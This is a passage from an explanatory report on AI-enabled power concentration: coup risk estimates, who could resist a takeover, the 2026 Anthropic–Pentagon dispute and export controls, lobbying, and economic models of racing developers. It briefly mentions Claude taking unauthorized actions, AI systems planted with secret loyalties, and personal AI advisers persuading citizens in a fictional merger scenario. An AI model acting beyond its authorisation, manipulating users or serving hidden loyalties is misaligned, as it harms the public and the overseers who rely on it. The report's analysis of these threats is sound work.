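The comparison between actors is more informative than the total. Torges thinks most of the risk involves a head of government. The two routes that add most to his estimate are an autocrat overtaking the democracies and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because he thinks the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

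This ranking makes sense even if you distrust the percentages. A head of government already commands an army and needs AI mainly to get around the people who can restrain him. The chief executive of an AI company has the AI but would have to acquire or build an army while the state still has its own.

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 272 experts covers a wider range of opinion. For this part of the study, the experts rated only risks within their own expertise. They assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for late 2025 to late 2030.

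Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The top three all scored 3.49, so the order among these four means little. The panel estimated an 18 per cent chance that power centralisation would cause a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 per cent). Assuming practical precautions, the estimate fell to 11 per cent. The estimate for competition between developers fell by more than half, to 7 per cent, under the same kind of precautions, so the panel seems to think the risk from power centralisation is harder to reduce. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

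In a separate question, all the experts could choose three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Power centralisation was chosen by 23.5 per cent, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

The study is good evidence that specialists worry about concentrated power, but almost no evidence about coups. Its definition of power centralisation also covers inequality and the unfair distribution of benefits, so experts who feared a few enormously rich companies would have chosen the same item as experts who feared a military takeover. Although similar, the 18 per cent and Torges's 23 per cent concern different events over very different periods.

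### Who could stop a takeover?

The most obvious objection is that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours itself says. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If they are right, the historical record becomes much weaker evidence against coups as armies automate. It is still a strong reason to doubt that a military coup will happen in the next few years. It is a weak reason to doubt democratic backsliding, which mostly doesn't depend on soldiers' cooperation.

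Other powerful people would also resist, because most of them stand to lose from a takeover, as does nearly everyone else. They have the means to resist because wealth is still widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 per cent. A company that tried to become as powerful as a state would have to grow enormously first, and its government, its competitors and other countries would have time to react unless it grew extremely fast.

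This objection is much stronger against a company executive than against a head of government. The police, the intelligence agencies and the tax office can restrain an ambitious company, but a head of government who wants to abuse his office is in charge of them. Resistance then has to come from the legislature, the courts, voters, and officials who disobey, and automation would leave fewer such officials.

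Gunitsky raises a different doubt, based on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. AI systems need people to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge that work. A ruler who replaces thousands of officials with AI therefore becomes dependent on a few engineers. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who were supposed to protect emperors and ended up choosing them. The engineers could delay a warning by a few hours, or make a face-recognition system fail on the day a rival marches on the capital.

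Russia's behaviour suggests that governments take their dependence on computer specialists seriously. When these specialists began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages instead of threatening them. Many autocracies will also depend on foreigners. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre central to the UAE's plans.

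Officials can also resist automation. China's Zero Trust system searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption and flagged 8,700 officials. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

Engineers are a serious obstacle as long as AI depends on them. But Gunitsky's objection does not apply to the AI that concerns Davidson and colleagues, which can maintain and improve itself. Engineers who can cut off a ruler's information can bring down a tyrant, but they can also sell their help to a worse one or take power themselves. An automated state might therefore be less stable than its ruler hopes and still be no safer for its citizens.

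Finally, AI may help people hold leaders to account. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls AI a crucial tool of repression, but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder for autocrats to hide. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise.

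That would be most useful in the early stages of backsliding, when exposure can still make a leader lose an election or a court case. It would do little once nobody in a ruler's forces cares what voters have learned. Citizens would also need AI that the would-be rulers did not control. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, two AI companies want to merge, which would give them control of 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. People ask their personal AI advisers whether the merger is a good idea. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of the two companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that it is in the national interest.

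## How do governments and AI companies gain power over each other?

Having few AI developers makes it easier for a government to keep a dangerous model off the market, because it has fewer suppliers to stop. It also makes it harder for the government to get a model for its own use, because it needs only one willing supplier but has fewer to ask. Officials can block a closed model with one letter to its developer, but they cannot recall an open-weight one. Suppose each developer has an even chance of refusing some military use on principle. A government with one developer to ask would be turned down half the time. If it could ask four that decide independently, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴).

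An AI supplier has power over a government that cannot quickly replace it, just as it would have power over hospitals that had dismissed the staff who could work without its model.

In 2026 the Trump administration demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Later that year, it made the company withdraw its two most advanced models.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

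American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

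That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed evidence. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For instance, an official may lawfully read any one person's public posts, but would need a machine to read everyone's.

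On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

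On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which supply most of its compute and also sell to the armed forces.

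Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so the rivals' contracts presumably allow it.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other models. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, expected to finish the move that month, about seven months after the break. He said military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on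 one model", whichever company had made it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sensitive defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two judges to one |
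| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Next step | Government appeal expected | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no support for the department's main fear, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael had warned of this in a memo, but once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see it, change it or switch it off. Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

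The appeals court was instead worried that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that this had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining a military operation. The two courts' findings are compatible, because a company may be unable to interfere with a model it has handed over, but the model will still refuse the tasks it was trained to decline.

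The legal dispute is mostly about intent. The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that these words cover "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares the dissenting judge's worry that any contractor who openly enforces a limit on how the government uses its product could now count as a saboteur.

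Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

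The dispute can be seen as legitimate public control. The president is elected, unlike Amodei, and a supplier with a veto over military operations would hold the kind of power that critics of AI companies fear. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

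That argument justifies buying from another company, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the same. But the argument doesn't justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, or explain why, within weeks of the ban, officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model. News reports said the National Security Agency had already begun to deploy it. The ban looks much more like an attempt to make an example of Anthropic than like protection against a saboteur.

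The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that developers will refuse to help a government abuse its power. A would-be autocrat would most want AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to supply it for those uses, said it lost billions of dollars in business, and was nearly replaced within seven months. Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on the state because competition kept the state from depending on the company.

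### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

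Lutnick used Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials do not have to write a general rule or ask for comments first. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order reached users there.

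One weakness in the legal basis is that export controls were designed for things that cross borders, such as chips and blueprints. When somebody in Paris asks Claude a question, the model's weights stay in the data centre and only the answer is sent to Paris. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether the provider has exported anything. No court ruled on this because the dispute ended in less than three weeks. Lutnick first exempted a list of named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

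OpenAI restricted access to its new GPT-5.6 models without a letter from the government. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer them only to a limited group of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

The process was formally voluntary. In early June Trump had signed an executive order calling for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A mandatory system would have needed a basis in statute, which the order did not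 claim to have.

A request is harder to refuse when the person making it has just shut down a competitor's product. Suppose cooperating means 30 days of restricted sales for a developer, while refusing carries a one-in-five chance of an order that keeps the model off the market for a year. Refusing then means an average of 73 days off the market (0.2 × 365), so a sensible executive cooperates. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, but nobody could have known that on 12 June, and that uncertainty is a large part of why the threat works.

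For this reason, Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers therefore have to guess what will satisfy officials, which gives officials more discretion than an ordinary licensing law would. The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, warns that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might serve the public at first but later restrict speech.

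The export controls could be seen as public control of a dangerous product, since models of this class can find and exploit software flaws. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had been unwilling to address weaknesses in Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the controls once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. Even Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in statute.

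The argument that this was capture, meaning that the state bent a company to its will, rests on how officials acted. Lutnick sent the letter without public notice, and the company that received it was suing the administration. The head of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and raises the suspicion that officials were motivated less by fear of the model than by a desire to hurt a company they disliked.

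The limits on GPT-5.6 count against the suspicion that the government singled out Anthropic, because OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes them as settling the question. But OpenAI got a request before its release, while Anthropic got an order after its release. This could reflect favouritism, or officials may just have learned from a clumsy first attempt. The government probably acted because it genuinely feared cyberattacks, though hostility may help explain how it acted.

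### Lobbying, elections and the railroads

Companies also seek influence over governments, and the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why industries with few firms have an advantage in doing so. Suppose a proposed rule would cost AI developers $1 billion a year in total. If four firms share the cost equally, each saves $250 million a year by defeating the rule, so any one of them could profitably pay for a $20 million campaign alone. If a thousand firms share it equally, each saves only $1 million a year, so each waits for somebody else to pay.

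Meta disclosed spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI, so these figures overstate how much more it spends on AI lobbying.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. That was more than six times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025.

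Firms are entitled to argue about laws that affect them, and they often understand the technology better than legislators do. The two groups also back opposing policies, so their spending partly cancels out. But each side suspects the other of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the officials meant to oversee it. Critics of Leading the Future think its investors are buying freedom from rules. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The theory behind this accusation is that large developers can afford to comply with rules that would put small ones out of business.

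Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet's effects on public life, compared AI companies with the railroads in *Prospect* in November 2026. American railroad history has examples of government and companies gaining power over each other. The federal government gave railroad companies more than 100 million acres of land. In return, some of them gave politicians free passes, and in the Crédit Mobilier scandal, insiders at the Union Pacific sold congressmen shares at a steep discount. Farmers who had only one railroad line to market had to pay whatever the railroad charged.

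In 1887, Congress created a commission to regulate the railroads. Five years later Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". But in December 1917, when the war effort needed the trains, President Wilson took over the railroads, and the government ran them until 1920.

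Unlike farmers who depended on a single railway line, AI users have an alternative, because anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best. Data centres are more like railroads, since they are expensive, fixed in place and easy for a government to find.

### Telling public control from capture

Officials who only wanted to protect the public would hold every developer's models to the same standard. Outsiders could check this if the administration published its framework, the results for each model and the reasons for each delay. It would be strong evidence of capture if a political donor's model failed a test and went on sale anyway, and evidence of honest regulation if officials held back a friendly company's model for the same flaw that had stopped an unfriendly company's model.

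The conditions officials attach would be just as revealing. Demanding that a developer close a loophole in its cyber safeguards relates to the danger, but demanding that it drop a lawsuit, sign a military contract or change how its model answers political questions does not. Officials would probably make such demands in private, so the best evidence is e-mails and draft contracts, which tend to come out only when somebody sues, as Michael's "very close" message did. If a developer gives in quietly, no such record comes out, so the known disputes may be those where pressure worked least well.

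To assess companies' influence on government, one can compare what a firm lobbies for with who would bear the burden. A developer that supports a rule covering only the largest models, including its own, is harder to accuse of trying to crush small rivals. It also matters whether legislators changed their votes after receiving donations, because donors often give to people who already agree with them.

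A government's dependence on a supplier is easier to measure, by how long the government would take to replace that supplier. The Department of War needed about seven months to replace Claude, when several developers had models of similar quality. If AI agents take over more of the department's work, or one developer's models become much better than the rest, the next replacement could take years, and the supplier could much more easily refuse an order, good or bad.

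## Does competition make developers take more risks?

Competition can push developers to release a model before they have made it safe, though it also let the Department of War replace Claude within months and has helped lower prices for everyone else. Economic models consistently predict unsafe early releases when the reward for being first is large enough, but they give different results on whether more competitors make the problem worse. Developers have loosened some safety commitments with their rivals in mind, though one recently slowed down slightly without waiting for the others.

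### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100, and each has a new model that needs a few more months of safety testing. If both wait, or both release early, they split the market evenly. If only one releases early, it takes a further amount *a* from its rival, called its first-mover advantage. Releasing early also costs a firm 10 in expected liability, the average amount it would pay for harm done by the undertested model.

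If *a* is 20, one firm's earnings are as follows:

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 40 | 60 |
| Firm waits | 30 | 50 |

A firm gets 40 rather than 30 by releasing early if its rival does the same, and 60 rather than 50 if its rival waits. Both firms therefore release early and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety to keep up and all of them end up worse off.

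If *a* is only 5, a firm that releases early by itself gets 50 + 5 − 10 = 45, so both firms wait. They also wait if *a* is 20 but liability rises to 25, because releasing early alone then brings 50 + 20 − 25 = 45. The firms race only when the first-mover advantage is larger than the expected liability.

The table leaves out the externality, which is the damage the firm doesn't pay for. If each early release does 40 worth of damage on average and the firm pays 10, the other 30 has no effect on its decision. In this example, a firm without a rival would wait, because it would have the whole market either way.

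### How much liability is enough?

Higher liability stops the race, but too much of it would keep useful products off the market. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out the right amount for a single firm before they bring in a rival. In their model an AI product is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which. A safe product earns the firm a profit and also gives customers a consumer surplus, the value they get beyond the price they pay. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for part of the damage. The firm's incentives match society's when

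external harm ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit,

where the external harm is the part of the damage that the firm does not pay for.

Suppose a safe product would bring $1 billion in profit and $3 billion in consumer surplus, and an unsafe one would do $20 billion of damage. The condition holds if the firm is liable for a quarter of the damage, or $5 billion, because it would get a quarter of the safe product's total benefit. The external harm is then $15 billion, which is three times the firm's liability, just as the consumer surplus is three times the profit.

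In a simple choice between releasing the product and dropping it, society gains from a release if the chance that the product is unsafe is below one in six. A firm that is liable for $5 billion uses the same cut-off. If it were liable for only $2 billion, it would release a product with up to a one-in-three chance of being unsafe. If it had to pay the full $20 billion, it would drop any product with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, and customers would lose products that were worth the risk.

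This rule leads to efficient decisions but can be unfair, because victims bear three-quarters of the loss and many of them may never have been customers. It also assumes that the firm can pay. Liability law may not work this way in practice.

### Releasing too early, or too late

When a firm has a rival, the right level of liability may not be enough. Choi and colleagues compare the choices two competing firms make with the choices that would maximise their joint profit. Each firm can release its product in the first of two periods, or use that period to test it and then decide whether to release it in the second. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and the damage stops.

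Some invented numbers show how their formulas work. The market is worth 100 in each period, a product has a 12 per cent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product costs a firm that serves the whole market 900 in liability. Releasing without testing therefore brings in 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 900, an average loss of 20. If testing is perfect, the firms would do best together by waiting. But a firm that releases first, and whose product is safe, will keep 75 per cent of the market in the second period instead of 50. That is worth 25 to it if the rival's product is safe too. (If the rival's product is unsafe, the rival never enters.)

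Whether a firm goes first depends on how similar the products are. If their risks are unrelated, the chance that both are safe is 0.88², or about 77 per cent, so the expected gain from going first is about 19. That is slightly less than the loss of 20, so neither firm wants to start. If the products would share any flaw, the chance that both are safe is 88 per cent and the expected gain is 22, which exceeds the loss, so both firms release at once. Choi and colleagues consider this a realistic worry because developers increasingly build AI products in the same way, often on the same few models.

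Even when neither firm wants to release first, each may release if it expects the other to. Suppose the firms' risks are unrelated and one firm expects its rival to release. If it also releases, it will serve only half the market in the first period and so bear only half of the loss, which is 10. If it waits, it will lose about 19 in later sales. The firms therefore have two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and a worse one in which both release. A rumour about a rival's launch date could be enough to make both release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

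Competition can also make firms wait too long. If two products share a design and testing is poor, the best available test is to let the rival go first and see what happens. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the shared design is unsafe, liability is 100, tests catch 70 per cent of unsafe products, and a firm that goes first keeps only 55 per cent of the market. The same formulas then give these earnings over both periods:

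| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 10 | 2 |
| Firm waits | 18 | 5 |

Here each firm always does better by waiting, so both wait and earn about 5 each, though they would have earned 10 each by releasing together and learning from the result. The wait is "too long" only in the sense that it lowers their profits. It may be better for the people whom an unsafe product would have hurt.

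In the model, firms release too early at lower levels of danger and wait too long at higher ones. When the danger is high enough, the problem disappears because no firm enters the market. Better tests do not always help. For a single firm that values the model's two periods equally, tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe products make no difference, because the firm will either release at once or never.

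The weakest assumption, at least for frontier models, is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, because nobody can recall published or stolen weights. Choi and colleagues note that early release loses its value as an experiment if the firm can't withdraw the product. This strengthens the case for waiting in the same situations where malicious actors could do the most with the model.

The size of the first-mover advantage in AI depends on what firms are competing for. Developers have overtaken one another every few months, which suggests that being first to release a chatbot brings little lasting advantage. Being first may matter more in future. Choi and colleagues point out that AI agents are harder to replace once they have learned a customer's habits. And if AI research speeds up as much as Cotra expects, a lead of a few months could be worth far more than any plausible liability.

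### More competitors, more danger?

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. One team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. In the model, extra teams and extra hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing more about how far along everyone is, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little less caution would put it in front. Abraham, Kavner and Moon object in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the model leaves out what motivates the teams to invest.

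*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to be first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A likely reason is that the resources a firm puts into safety do the most good if that firm wins, and each firm is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

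The model also has a critical number of firms, below which building AGI is worth the risk to the firm that succeeds. If there are more firms than that, they keep racing even though the winner would, on average, be better off if nobody had built AGI.

When each firm gets more resources, such as chips, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether it is safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then put more into both speed and safety. So a government that restricted chips to slow the race might make a small group of developers less careful.

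Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about how the number of firms affects risk. In his model, firms choose how much to restrict a risky technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, which helps a firm win customers, but beyond an unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone. One firm crossing the threshold is enough, so the risk depends on the least careful firm. A single firm would stay at the safe level. The risk is highest with two firms and falls with each additional firm.

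The reason is that a firm gains less from recklessness when it has more rivals. Getting slightly ahead of its only rival gains it a good deal, but if it gets slightly ahead of one of nine rivals, it still has eight others to beat. A catastrophe is just as bad for the firm however many others it destroys. In an ordinary pollution problem, by contrast, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the damage as the number of polluters grows, so more polluters means more pollution.

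In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much to a firm as a catastrophe would cost it. His formula gives the following chances of catastrophe when the firms settle on the safest outcome that competition allows:

| Number of firms | A small edge helps moderately | A small edge is nearly decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

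A firm whose technology is 10 per cent more powerful than its only rival's wins 57 per cent of the time in the middle column and 95 per cent of the time in the right-hand column. Going from two firms to ten cuts the risk by at least half, but making a technological lead nearly decisive multiplies the risk by six to eight.

The two papers share an author, Polborn, and reach different results because they make different assumptions. In the 2026 model, safety takes resources that a firm could have used to move faster, and the prize goes to whichever firm finishes first. In the 2025 model, caution takes no resources directly, every firm ends up with a product, and the firms compete on how powerful their products are. The 2026 model better describes a race to automate AI research, if the winner would leave everyone else behind. The 2025 model is closer to today's market, in which several developers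 sell similar AI systems at the same time.

Even in the 2025 model, an extra competitor helps only if it is no more reckless than the others. The firm that values winning most sets the level of risk for all of them, because the rest gain nothing by being more careful than it is. With two firms, as in the middle column, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent. If a third firm joins that values winning three times as much, the same formula gives about 15 per cent. The more firms there are, the more likely it is that one of them values winning much more than the others.

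Both models imply that a monopoly would be safest, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can help. But the firms in these models cause harm only by building something too fast or with too few restrictions. The models leave out firms that spy on customers, plant a secret loyalty in an AI system or help a president stay in office. A merger that reduced the pressure to race would also mean that a bad actor had fewer people to corrupt or take control of.

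### Wouldn't developers suffer too?

One objection is that executives would surely be careful, because they live in the same world as everyone else, and an AI that killed millions of people or wrecked the economy would ruin the companies that built it.

Suppose two firms are equally likely to build AGI first. AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, but there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each firm loses 150. A firm that races can expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150, or −50. If one firm drops out, its rival builds AGI anyway, and the firm that dropped out can expect −75. Both choices have an expected loss, but the loss from racing is smaller. UChicago Harris quotes Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers behind the 2026 model, as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

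Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change which choice is better. Racing now brings −725 and dropping out −750, so racing is still better by 25. Each player expects the same loss from the catastrophe whether they race or drop out, so its size does not deter anyone from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result for the timing of deployment. The paper also cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that people who face a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and invest less in reducing it.

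The cancellation happens only if the rival would create the same danger alone. If dropping out lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 50 to 40 per cent, the firm in the example would still race when its loss from a catastrophe was 150, since racing would bring −50 and dropping out −60. But if the loss was 1,500, racing would bring −725 and dropping out −600, so the firm would quit. The objection therefore applies when a developer believes that its own restraint makes a difference.

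*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that restraint often makes a difference, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also argues that people exaggerate what the winner would gain. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, too, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its competitors to slow down, and all of them may end up better off. Polborn's earlier model predicts a worse outcome for a firm that restrains itself while the others carry on. But when firms choose at the same time, that model has several possible outcomes, including one in which every firm is as reckless as possible. Polborn notes that only the safest of these outcomes remains possible if firms choose one after another and can see the earlier choices.

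The prospect of a larger catastrophe may do little to make a developer stop alone, but it gives both developers a much better reason to agree to stop. In the example above, such an agreement would save each firm 50 if a catastrophe cost it 150, and 725 if it cost 1,500. Abraham and colleagues, who model two countries instead of two firms, find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of racing exceed the advantage of being first.

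For most misuse, the objection fails for a simpler reason: the victims, not the developer, bear nearly all the harm.

### Have developers cut safety to keep up?

The clearest evidence is in the companies' own safety policies, where each sets out what it will do before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

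Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy to drop an unconditional promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

The firms in the models reason this way, and the reasoning has some merit, because a company protects fewer people by withholding a dangerous capability if criminals can already get it from another company. But once several companies have such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all the others, as in Polborn's model. The clauses are better evidence of what developers would be willing to do than of what they have done, because developers may not use their right to weaken a safeguard.

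Testing times are more direct evidence. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts may be true, since competitive pressure also gives a company reason to automate. The number of days is a poor measure of how good the testing is, but skilled testers find some dangerous abilities only after weeks of looking.

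By mid-2026, many people inside the companies were describing their situation in the economists' terms. Staff at the leading developers circulated a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the ability to slow AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "we must coordinate to slow down the race". It also lists obstacles to a slowdown, including American fears of falling behind China and the roughly 40 per cent of the stock market that depends on hopes for AI.

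Two companies then did slow down for a while, but only after something had gone wrong. In August, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features in the meantime. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Neither company stopped altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

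### Anthropic's six-week delay

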